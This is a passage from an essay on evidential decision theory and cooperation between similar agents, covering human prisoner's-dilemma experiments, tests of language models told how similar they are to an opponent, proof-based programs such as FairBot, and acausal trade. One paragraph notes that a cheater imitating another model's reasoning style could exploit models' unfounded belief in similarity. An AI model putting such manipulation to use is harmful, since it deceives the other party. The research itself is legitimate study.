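Even a strong link between two parties may not help once a party knows its own inclinations. In the earlier example of a common prior, a reciprocator has an 82% chance of meeting another reciprocator, while a cheat has a 22% chance of meeting one. Suppose reciprocators cooperate in a single game and cheats defect. If Rose did not know her own type, cooperating would be worth about 1.64 under the evidential rule and defecting about 1.44.

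But suppose Rose notices a generous impulse before she chooses. She then already knows that she is a reciprocator and puts Bill's chance of cooperating at 82%, so she learns nothing new from her choice and expects 2.64 from defecting. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this kind of reasoning to argue that evidential decision theory usually leads to the same choice as causal decision theory. Rose can escape this reasoning only if her final decision, and not just the impulse behind it, is linked to Bill's.

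There may also be no fact that settles what *s* is, in which case each party's figure depends on its own beliefs. Suppose that Rose and Bill are programs that can read each other's code but cannot work out everything it will do. Rose wonders whether Bill would cooperate if she committed to cooperating with anyone who did the same. Using rules of thumb learned from earlier predictions, she predicts that he would not, so she makes no commitment. Bill, using his own rules of thumb, predicts that he would have cooperated. Since she never makes the commitment, nothing ever shows either prediction to be wrong.

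A proof can refute a wrong guess about a theorem, but if Rose's program never makes the commitment, no experiment reveals what Bill would have done if it had. Two parties could therefore agree about everything that actually happens, disagree about *s*, and keep missing deals that both want.

Talking doesn't fully solve this, because Bill has to use his own rules of thumb to judge whether Rose's offer predicts what she will do. Rose could occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens, but a random defection could also wreck a working arrangement. The problem is smallest for near copies. It may also be small for very capable reasoners, if there are only a few good ways to predict complicated programs and such reasoners all find them, but how far they would converge is an open question.

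### People who do not know the other's choice

People sometimes act as though their own choices were evidence about a stranger's. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 80 Princeton students a series of prisoner's dilemmas, each presented as a one-time meeting with a new opponent. Each player earned 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator 25. Sometimes the students learned the other player's choice before making their own.

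| What the student knew | Students cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player defected | 3% |
| The other player cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's choice | 37% |

Students who thought through both possibilities should have cooperated between 3% and 16% of the time when they didn't know the other player's choice. Instead, in about a quarter of the sets of three matching games, the student defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

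Evidential decision theory can explain this pattern. Once Rose knows what Bill did, her choice is no longer evidence about his, so she defects. While she doesn't know, cooperation can be worthwhile, and with these payoffs it is stable if *s* is above about 18%.

Shafir and Tversky doubted that the students believed they could influence the other player. They called the behaviour "quasi-magical thinking", meaning that people act as if they had such influence without believing it. They also suggested that players see the game as a joint problem until they learn the other's choice, when only their own payoff is left to decide. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from evidential reasoning. As students, the players could also assume that their opponents were much like themselves.

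### Language models told how similar they are

Researchers can vary similarity directly with language models. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma with the cap game's payoffs. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was between 0% and 100% similar to its own, varying the figure in steps of ten percentage points. They also said that both agents saw this figure and that each wanted only to maximise its own points. Each model made ten decisions at every level.

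When the instructions did not mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as recent models also did in CoopEval.

| Model | Response as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, and reach full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates up to 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to never |
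| GPT-5.4 Mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

The six models that reached full cooperation came close to the theory's prediction, since 60% was the first score tested above the 50% threshold. Kundu and colleagues retested five models after raising the value of cooperation, which lowered the threshold to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate almost fully at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as the theory predicts. Gemini's switch was sharpest when it reasoned the most.

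The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. A second model sorted the reasons they gave into 17 kinds. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every level of similarity, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. At a score of 40%, Qwen calculated that cooperating was worth 0.8 and defecting 1.0, worked out that cooperating would be worth more only above 50%, and defected.

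When told that they were 100% similar to the other player, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered as a causal theorist would, that defection dominates and so a player who reasons identically will also see this and defect. This is the objection to Howard's two students, and it may explain why Claude cooperated less at the highest similarity scores. At 80%, Claude sometimes treated the score as the probability that the other player would copy its choice, and calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4.

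These were mostly cheaper models, and the experimenters kept reasoning low where they could control it, except in the tests of reasoning effort. Stronger models may respond differently. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

The wording also mattered. When the experimenters gave the same information as a percentage of difference instead of similarity, Claude defected every time, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. An earlier version of the instructions described the model only as a certain percentage similar to its opponent. Some models took this to mean a general likeness, others a correlation between answers, and others the probability that both were drawing from the same distribution.

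A third player made cooperation harder. In a game where three players could each contribute to a common pool, only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity onward, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. The theoretical threshold for cooperating was still 50%, because each extra contribution helps whether or not the third player also contributes. The models may have thought both other players had to contribute too, which at 50% similarity would happen only a quarter of the time.

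### Scores that mean nothing

A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it reflects how the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models took this into account by naming the test that had supposedly produced the score. Some tests were relevant, such as a set of problems like Newcomb's, and others were deliberately useless, such as comparing random coin tosses or die rolls that the experimenters had assigned to each model.

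The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to high scores based on random noise. Only DeepSeek and Gemma discounted these meaningless scores, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the experimenters told them only that a score existed but was unavailable. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

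The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models. One method measured how often two models gave the same answers on a test. In the other, a model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged how similar they were to its own, without seeing its own answers. The table gives the models' average payoffs when they played with these scores. A payoff of 1 means everyone defects, and 2 means everyone cooperates.

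| Test behind the score | Agreement between answers | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Problems like Newcomb's | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the test of expert knowledge, the models rarely gave the same answers but still judged themselves similar. Their high payoffs in that row therefore come from a belief in similarity that their answers do not support. A cheater that learned to imitate another model's style of reasoning could presumably exploit such a belief.

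Kundu and colleagues rank the best of these scores, 1.73, among those of the top mechanisms for getting language models to cooperate. But they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, CoopEval's models earned slightly more, 1.77, just by keeping the same partner.

Other studies from 2026 support the idea that models respond to expected similarity. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. Models cooperated with a copy of themselves because they expected it to choose as they did, and they cooperated just as much with a stranger when they expected the same of it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compared 276 pairs of models and found that pairs with more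 similar internal representations cooperated more, even after allowing for differences in size and performance.

In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (2026), Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues let agents infer how similar they were to their partners instead of giving them a score. The agents could see how they and their partner had behaved with each other, or how each had behaved with the same third parties. Agents that planned ahead settled into stable cooperation. The researchers explain this by modeling an agent as uncertain about its own future choices, so its deliberation is evidence about a similar partner. They set out the underlying theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Two strangers could use the records from third parties, though each would need to trust the other's record.

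### Programs that read each other's code

If the parties are programs, they may not need to estimate similarity. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to choose on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

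The simplest cooperative program, which Howard and the economist R. Preston McAfee had described in the 1980s, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If Rose and Bill both submit it in the cap game, each gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects and he gets at most 1. This works for causal reasoners too, because Bill causes Rose's program to act differently when he changes his own.

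But two strangers are very unlikely to write identical programs. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that even adding a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, would make the original defect against the altered copy. A programmer could list other acceptable programs, but only those she thought of in advance. The two programs also cannot simply run each other to see what they do, because each would wait forever for the other to finish.

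Barasz and colleagues solved the problem with logical proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no other program can exploit it.

When two FairBots meet, each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other, so the outcome is not obvious. It depends on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

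Suppose Rose and Bill have written separate versions of FairBot. Let *A* be the statement that Rose's program cooperates and *B* the statement that Bill's does.

1. If *A* has a proof, Bill's program finds it and cooperates, so *B* is true.
2. If *B* has a proof, Rose's program finds it and cooperates, so *A* is true.
3. Therefore, if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, "*A* and *B*" is true.
4. The formal system can prove all this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "*A* and *B*".
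5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

A more trusting program might cooperate unless it can prove that the other will defect. Surprisingly, when two such programs meet, they both defect, because the same argument lets them prove that both will defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that would cooperate with anyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, because FairBot could have got 3 instead of 2 by defecting. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The table gives each row program's payoff against each column program.

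| Program | Always cooperates | Always defects | Exact-copy program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Exact-copy program** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other even though their code is different. Two versions of FairBot can also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages or use different formal systems, provided those systems share enough logic. Strangers therefore need much less in common than the exact-copy program requires. But Barasz and colleagues ran into obstacles when they tried to define a best program, and PrudentBot would defect against a stranger that cooperated with everyone.

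A real program also has limited time to search for proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such programs, so two FairBots can still cooperate if each searches far enough. But finding proofs about complicated programs can take too much computing to be practical. The method also has no obvious application to large neural networks, because nobody can currently prove how a network will behave from its weights.

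### When only a score is visible

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens if programs see only a single number that measures how different they are. A mediator might supply this number, or the programs might learn that they come from the same code base.

In one example, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 4. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the measured difference between the two programs is no greater than some limit. The true difference is the gap between the two programs' limits, but each program receives that figure with a random error between 0 and 1 added.

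Suppose Rose and Bill both set a limit of 1. The true difference is 0, so neither ever sees a number above 1 and both always cooperate. If Rose lowers her limit to 0.8 to defect more often, the true difference becomes 0.2. Her program now cooperates 60% of the time and Bill's 80%. She gains 0.4 from her own defections but loses 0.6 because Bill cooperates less, so her average falls from 3 to 2.8.

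The cap game is a borderline case. Every two defections that Rose adds lead Bill to add one, which has the same effect as *s* = 1/2, so she would neither gain nor lose by lowering her limit.

In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, the score is fixed before the models choose, so they need some form of evidential reasoning to justify cooperating. In this game, Rose's choice of program changes the score, which affects what Bill's program does, so even a causal reasoner would cooperate.

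Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a single number describing how different the players are can, with a suitable measure of difference, support every outcome that gives each player more than the worst the other could force on it. Fully readable code can support the same outcomes, but many of them are bad or lopsided, and strangers would have to agree on one. More natural measures of difference narrow the choice. For a class of symmetric games that includes the cap game, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff.

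That equilibrium can be hard to find. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained two randomly initialised neural networks against each other, the networks generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only when both had been trained, before they met, to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random programs.

More information about the other side generally helps parties cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Jin, 2026) reports experiments with programs that had only partial information about their opponents. Greater transparency increased both the cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged in simulated evolution.

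### What a stranger has to reveal

These methods differ in how much a party has to reveal about itself and in what the other has to check.

| Method | What a party reveals | What the other must check |
|---|---|---|
| Superrationality | Only that it faces the same choice | That it reasons in the same way |
| Fixed similarity score | Enough of its past choices or reasoning to compare | That the score is honest and predicts this choice |
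| Exact-copy program | Its whole program | That the two texts match |
| FairBot or PrudentBot | Its whole program | A proof of what the program will do |
| Score that depends on the program | Its program, at least to whoever calculates the score | That the score is honest and responds to small changes |

Showing a program like FairBot can be a safe first move. Suppose Rose shows hers to Bill before he has written anything. If he ignores it and defects, each gets 1, as they would have anyway. If he submits a program that provably cooperates, each gets 2, and no other program would earn him more. When Rose had to hand over her cap first, she needed at least a 50% chance that Bill would reciprocate. With FairBot, she loses nothing in the game itself if he defects, so even a tiny chance that he will cooperate is enough.

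But she may lose something outside it, because her code could reveal what she values, how low a price she would accept or how to trick her, and she can't take this information back. Bill also has to be able to read the code, so the two need a shared programming language or some way to explain one.

Bill could show Rose a FairBot and then let a different program make his choice. This kind of substitution is the hardest thing to check for. To rule it out, Rose would again need physical access to his machine while it ran, or a trusted third party who could inspect it. Humans cannot use this method, because they cannot show their source code.

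## Trade between parties that can never meet

Rose can show Bill her source code only if a signal can travel between them. But Bill may live so far away that no signal from Rose will ever reach him, and she may have no direct evidence that he exists. *Acausal trade* is cooperation between parties that cannot affect each other, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does.

Each party uses what it has at home to produce something the other values, and no goods change hands. Suppose Rose wants the universe to contain music and Bill wants it to contain forests, and both care about this even in places they will never see. Rose lives on a wet planet where trees grow easily, and Bill lives among gifted musicians. If Rose plants forests and Bill pays for concerts, both get more of what they want. People commonly care about places they will never see. They give money to strangers in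 countries they will never visit and are upset when somebody destroys a distant archaeological site.

Rose's first move is to plant trees, because she predicts that Bill is paying for concerts. He can't see the trees, so he can't respond to them, and it makes no difference who acts first. Under causal decision theory, she should not plant any, however likely Bill is to cooperate, because planting uses up her land and doesn't cause any concerts. The same reasoning applies to the cap game with simultaneous choices. She has a reason to plant only if her choice is evidence about his, or if he bases his choice on a prediction of hers.

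### Sealed rooms

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) builds partly on a model that Stuart Armstrong published in 2017. In Armstrong's model, each agent lives in a sealed room and can act only there. Each agent exists with some probability, and the agents may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want.

Take two rooms, with Rose in one and perhaps Bill in the other. Rose can raise Bill's payoff easily at first, but each further bit of help takes more from her own, so raising his by *x* lowers hers by *x*²/2. Bill is in the same position. Each thinks there is a probability *q* that the other exists, and expects the other, if it exists, to reason the same way and give the same amount. Giving *x* is then worth

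*qx* − *x*²/2

to each on average, which is highest when *x* = *q*.

| Chance that the other exists | Each gives | Each loses by giving | Each receives on average | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

When the chance that a partner exists falls to a tenth of what it was, Rose's gain from trade falls to a hundredth. Rose is less likely to have a partner, and any partner she does have gives less because it doubts that she exists. Armstrong called this the "double decrease".

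In this example some trade is worthwhile at any probability, because the first bit of help takes almost nothing from the giver. If every unit of help took at least 0.2 from the giver, the two would not trade at all when *q* was below 20%.

Having many possible partners can make up for doubt about each one. If Rose can help each of 100 possible agents separately on these terms, and each has a 10% chance of existing, her average gain is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, as much as from one partner she is sure of. But some of those agents may exist and still not trade, because they have incompatible ideas of fairness or because their makers designed them never to trade in this way.

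Armstrong left out bargains that agents might have struck before they knew who they would be. Under such a bargain, Rose would owe help to every agent she could have been, including ones that don't exist. She seems to have little reason to keep it once she knows it gives her nothing.

### Detailed prediction or similar reasoning

So far Rose and Bill have each expected the other to reason as they do. They could instead predict each other in detail. Rose could commit to planting forests only if she predicts that Bill is paying for concerts, and Bill could commit to paying only if he predicts that Rose is planting. They don't have to be similar or share any values. If Rose secretly plans to back out at the last moment, Bill will foresee that too, provided he predicts well enough, and keep his money.

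If Rose and Bill each tried to simulate the other fully, the simulations would never finish, so they would need something like FairBot's proofs. FairBot can read its partner's code, but Rose would have to work out from physics, evolution and general reasoning which minds are likely to exist and how they think. Treutlein thinks this kind of trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

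In *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), Rose serves distant agents' values because her choice to do so is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere serve hers. She does not need a detailed model of anyone. Oesterheld (2017) introduced the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* by applying superrationality to a very large universe.

Treutlein doubts that the two approaches differ in principle. To judge how much evidence her choice gives about Bill's, Rose must work out what a similar but not identical mind would do in a similar but not identical position, while Bill tries to work out the same about her. Her conclusion may depend on how she has committed herself to respond to him, which brings back the problem of commitment races.

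### The premises of ECL

Oesterheld starts with a game for 20 people who think alike. Each can take $5 or give $2 to each of the other 19. If everyone takes the money, each gets $5, and if everyone gives, each gets $38. For an evidential reasoner, giving is worthwhile if it raises the chance that each other player gives by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a million other players, an increase of 0.00025 percentage points would be enough.

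To apply this reasoning to distant civilisations, Rose needs several premises:

- The universe, or a collection of universes, contains a vast number of agents that she can never affect.
- Some of them think about such decisions as she does, so her choice is evidence about theirs.
- She should take this evidence into account when she decides, even though her choice does not cause theirs.
- Some of these agents have different values from hers. If they all wanted the same things, they would have nothing to trade.
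- They care about what happens in her part of the universe.
- She can find out, at least roughly, what they value.
- She and they can sometimes do a lot for each other's values while giving up little of their own.

Oesterheld thinks modern physics makes a very large universe probable. Treutlein thinks a universe large enough for such trade is most likely infinite, but Treutlein's model covers only a finite number of agents. If there are infinitely many people like Rose, their total gain is infinite whether each gains $1 or $2, so adding up the gains gives no reason to prefer $2. Philosophers have proposed other ways to compare infinite totals, though none is fully satisfactory.

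Rose's choice could also be evidence that some agents will do the opposite. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to matter much, partly because opposites cannot dominate a large group. If Bill always does the opposite of Rose, and Ann always does the opposite of Bill, then Rose and Ann always do the same.

The premise about decision theory is still disputed. Some supporters argue that even a doubter should give ECL some weight, because if evidential decision theory is right, Rose's choice is linked to those of vast numbers of agents and far more is at stake. This argument is reasonable for someone torn between the theories, but someone who finds evidential decision theory absurd would be acting on it only because the stakes would be higher if it were true.

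Oesterheld illustrates the last premise with an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can produce 1 unit of value for her own cause, or 100 units for distant agents who also value things like art and science. If one of those agents lives in a world full of art and neglected suffering, it has a similar choice, and both gain if each helps the other.

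An agent that would defect whatever Rose did does not affect her decision, because her choice is no evidence of what that agent will do. In an ordinary first move, by contrast, a party has reason to hold back if a large share of its potential partners would cheat.

### Treutlein's model

Treutlein modelled ECL as a game of incomplete information. Each player is a separate universe with a civilisation in it. A civilisation's type, in Harsanyi's sense, is its values and its situation, including what it can do for other types' values. The players have a common prior over types.

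Treutlein also assumes that a player's total payoff is the sum of what it gets from each universe. This excludes some values, such as concern for the average happiness of everyone who exists.

With enough players, what a civilisation does for itself at home makes up a negligible part of its total. A civilisation of type *t* then gains from a compromise if

∑ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) *G*(*t*′) > *p*(*t* | *t*) *L*,

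where the sum covers all types *t*′ other than *t*. Here *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the chance, in the eyes of a type *t* civilisation, that another player has type *t*′. *G*(*t*′) is what the civilisation gains when a player of type *t*′ joins the compromise, and *L* is what it loses when another player of its own type joins.

That loss is easy to overlook. If Rose's reasoning leads her to plant forests, it also leads other music lovers who reason like her to do the same, and the universe loses the music they would have made.

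Treutlein gives an example with two equally common types of agent. Each agent can produce either 3 units of value for its own type or 2 units for each type, and all agents make the same choice. With ten other agents, an agent's type gets an average of 22 units if all compromise and 18 if none do. With only one other agent, it gets 4 units if both compromise and an average of 4.5 if neither does, because the agent gives up 1 unit by compromising and gains an average of only 0.5 from the other's compromise.

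A larger universe makes Rose's own sacrifice less important, but it doesn't change the proportion of agents who share her values. Suppose 70% of the other agents share them. If everyone compromises, each other agent is worth 2 to her. If nobody does, those who share her values are worth 3 each and the rest are worth 0, so the average is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Rose then loses from the compromise however many agents there are.

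### How fast the gains shrink

Agents can also divide their resources between the two sets of values. Suppose each has one unit and spends a share *x* on the other type's values and the rest on its own. Spending *r* on a set of values produces √*r*, so the first bit achieves the most. Let *q* be the chance that another agent has the other type's values. With very many agents, each of the others is worth

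(1 − *q*)√(1 − *x*) + *q*√*x*

to Rose on average. If *q* is the same for both types, the best share for each to give is

*x* = *q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²).

The table compares the result with what Rose would get without trade. The last two columns assume that each agent has a million units and that returns are logarithmic, so *r* units produce ln(1 + *r*). The first thousand units then produce half as much as the whole million.

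| *q* | Share given (square root) | Gain (square root) | Share given (logarithm) | Gain (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 90% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 28% |
| 1/10 | 1% | 0.6% | 10% | 8% |

Armstrong's double decrease occurs with square-root returns. Treutlein found that gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic returns, which Eric Drexler used in a 2019 model called "Paretotopia". An agent with logarithmic returns loses little value by giving away a tenth of its resources, so it still does so when *q* is 1/10. If returns did not diminish, these agents would gain nothing from trade, because they are all equally good at serving both sets of values.

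Both types can think that the other's values are rare, because each may take its own values as evidence that such values are common, like the reciprocators in the earlier example of a common prior. This kind of disagreement is bad for trade.

Suppose instead that both types agree that 90% of agents love music and 10% love forests. With square-root returns, if music lovers spend 5% of their resources on forests and forest lovers spend half of theirs on music, music lovers get about 5% more value than before and forest lovers get nearly three times as much. If each type believes that 90% of agents share its own values, each expects to gain only 0.6% from the best trade in which both give the same share.

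### Beliefs that make cooperation stable

If agents' choices are independent, the only Nash equilibrium in Treutlein's model is for each to serve its own values. Treutlein therefore uses the *dependency equilibrium*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share the same beliefs about what everyone will do. According to those beliefs, each action a player might take has an expected result, given that the player takes it, at least as good as that of any alternative.

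In the cap game, suppose Rose and Bill are almost certain that both will give their caps, but believe that if one keeps a cap, the other will too. Each then expects 2 from giving and 1 from keeping, so both giving is a dependency equilibrium. Both keeping is one as well, because every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

Treutlein extended a result of Spohn's by proving that any definite plan is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as in some Nash equilibrium. In the proof, everyone expects the others to follow the plan, and anyone who departs from it expects the others to behave as in the Nash equilibrium.

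The theorem shows that belief in a bargain can be consistent, but it gives Rose no reason to hold that belief about an actual stranger. The same proof works for an even bargain and for one that gives Bill almost all the gain. Treutlein acknowledges that dependency equilibria alone do little to narrow what the players should believe.

Nobody has observed an acausal trade, and nobody could observe both sides of a trade between parties that can never affect each other. Treutlein's result about dependency equilibria is a theorem. The percentages in the table come from simple models with convenient payoffs and beliefs. We can only conjecture that there are distant agents who want different things from us and whose choices are linked to ours. Experiments with copies of a language model can show how such agents might reason, but not whether any exist beyond our reach.

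### Finding the same compromise

Rose can benefit distant agents only if she knows something about what they want. If she guesses wrong, she may plant forests for agents who wanted lakes. Oesterheld suggests looking for clues in biological and cultural evolution, since these may favour similar values elsewhere, but he expects the evidence to be weak. Supporters of ECL often recommend leaving the details to better-informed successors and, for now, choosing actions that many value systems would welcome. This makes a bad guess less likely, but it also makes ECL harder to distinguish from ordinary tolerance.

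Even agents who know each other's values may not agree on a compromise. Oesterheld gives an example with three cake owners who think alike but cannot talk. The first has one strawberry and one vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. Each sends cake to the others without knowing what will arrive. In the table, a cake of the less-liked flavour is worth 1, and a cake of either flavour is worth 1 to the third owner.

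| Owner | No exchange | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

In plan A, the first owner ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. In plan B, the first owner gives up the strawberry cake and the other two share it. Both plans, and countless others, are better for everyone than no exchange. Although the owners reason similarly, they can't use that to work out which plan to follow, because their positions are different.

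Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, and Treutlein proved that they must do so to avoid wasting possible gains. The cooperators still need a way to set the weights. One option is to rescale payoffs so that each agent's payoffs vary by the same amount, but Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise.

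Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution could be a focal point because it is simple and many civilisations might discover it first. As evidence, Treutlein notes that searches for academic papers found more than ten times as many on Nash's solution as on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, but admits that Nash's fame and head start may explain this. In the cake example, Nash's rule favours plan B because the product of the gains is 4.5, compared with 2 for plan A.

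To apply the rule, agents also have to agree on what would happen without a deal. Suppose Bill can spend $1 to give Rose $10. He can also keep his dollar and either give her nothing or let her have $1 at no loss to himself. If she thinks he would let her have that $1 without a deal, she counts her gain from his help as $9, while he may count it as $10.

If agents choose what they would do without a deal in order to strengthen their bargaining position, the default could even be a threat. Treutlein shows that Nash's bargaining rule with such a default can leave an agent worse off than if everyone had just served their own values.

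Supporters of ECL have a partial answer to these problems. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden counts deciding how to make choices as an action. Rose and Bill may have no similar physical actions available, but both can decide to give more weight to the values of agents like themselves. Supporters hope that many agents would find it natural to commit to serving their partners' combined values. I think this makes it more plausible that agents in different positions face the same decision. But they could all make that commitment and still weight those values differently, just as the cake owners could all agree to share and still follow different plans.

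### Who belongs to the bargain

In ordinary trade, a trader would leave out anyone who had nothing to offer them. Oesterheld argues that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives the trader a reason to include such people. In his example, people who think alike stand in a long line, and each can either take $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person who helped them. But someone who doesn't know their place in line can reason that the person before them probably makes the same choice, so giving is evidence that they will receive $5.

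If people know their places in the line, the argument can fail. The person at the front has nobody to receive from, so they take the $2. The next person foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. A civilisation that learned it was the most powerful would be at the front of such a line. Oesterheld proposes that agents commit before they learn their position.

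Smaller groups may also break away. If Rose and Bill can help each other but Ann can help neither, Rose and Bill may get less from a bargain that includes Ann than from a private deal. Treutlein shows that Nash's solution is sometimes unstable in this way. When payoffs add up across universes, some stable compromise always exists if a group that leaves must expect the others to choose, among the efficient ways of pursuing their own interests, the one that harms it most. If the others would instead just serve their own values, there may be no stable compromise, partly because two agents' cooperation can harm a third.

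Oesterheld warns that agents who look for rules that exclude others should expect other agents to look for rules that exclude them. This would discourage Rose from leaving Ann out, but only if Rose's decision is linked to the decisions of agents who could leave her out.

### Cheating that nobody can detect

Rose will never find out whether Bill paid for any concerts. She could save her land by planting a few trees and calling it a forest. Oesterheld replies that if Rose only pretends to cooperate, her pretense is evidence that similar agents are only pretending too. She therefore has a reason to be sincere even though nobody can check.

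This answers the worry about cheating better than the worry about mistakes. A trader who misjudges a customer loses some salt and learns from it. If Rose has misjudged how closely her choices are linked to those of distant agents, she will never find out, and she may keep planting forests as her side of a trade that doesn't exist.

### Agents who think alike may want the same things

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should change what humans, early AI systems or, probably, advanced superintelligences do. In DiGiovanni's rough model of decision-making, agents should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

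This matters because compromise also brings a loss in Treutlein's model, where each agent can produce either 3 for its own values or 2 for each type's, and half of the other agents share Rose's values. Rose gains 2 whenever an agent of the other type joins the compromise and loses 1 whenever one of her own type does. Suppose her joining makes each agent of her own type 1 percentage point more likely to join, but each agent of the other type only 0.4 points more likely.

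| Other agents | Extra joiners of her type | Extra joiners of the other type | Net effect of these joiners on Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |

A larger universe increases her loss. She gains only if her link to the other type is more than half as strong as her link to her own type.

One argument for expecting such a difference is that two agents need more than the same decision theory for their decisions to be linked. They also need compatible evidence and similar ways of interpreting it, and small differences in mood or circumstance may be enough to break the link. Rose before lunch probably reasons much more like Rose after lunch than like a randomly chosen alien who accepts the same decision theory. If such close similarity usually comes from a shared history, that history will probably have shaped the agents' values too.

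Oesterheld noted in 2017 that cooperators might form clusters if correlations were especially strong among agents with the same values. But he also argued that how an agent makes decisions does not determine what it wants. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik, who both reject purely causal reasoning but have very different values. This is weaker evidence about aliens than about people, because Yudkowsky and Tomasik belong to the same species and read many of the same arguments.

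Supporters of ECL reply to worries about weak correlation by pointing to the number of agents. If each ball in a box of a million has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Likewise, Rose's choice may be linked to those of many agents even if the chance of a link with each is tiny. This is a good answer if the links are equally weak for all agents, but it does not help if they are weaker with agents whose values differ from hers, as the table shows.

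I think this is the most serious objection to ECL, because it concerns the one quantity a larger universe cannot make up for. Trade may still be possible, because with strongly diminishing returns Rose could do so much for the other type at so little loss that even a weak link would be enough. But nobody has measured either link, and it is unclear how anyone could.

In a note linking to the essay, DiGiovanni wrote that the case "basically holds up", and separately called equilibrium a misleading way to think about acausal trade. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation where some of the work on ECL took place, no longer treats the subject as a priority, according to its *Overview*.

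### Norms instead of separate deals

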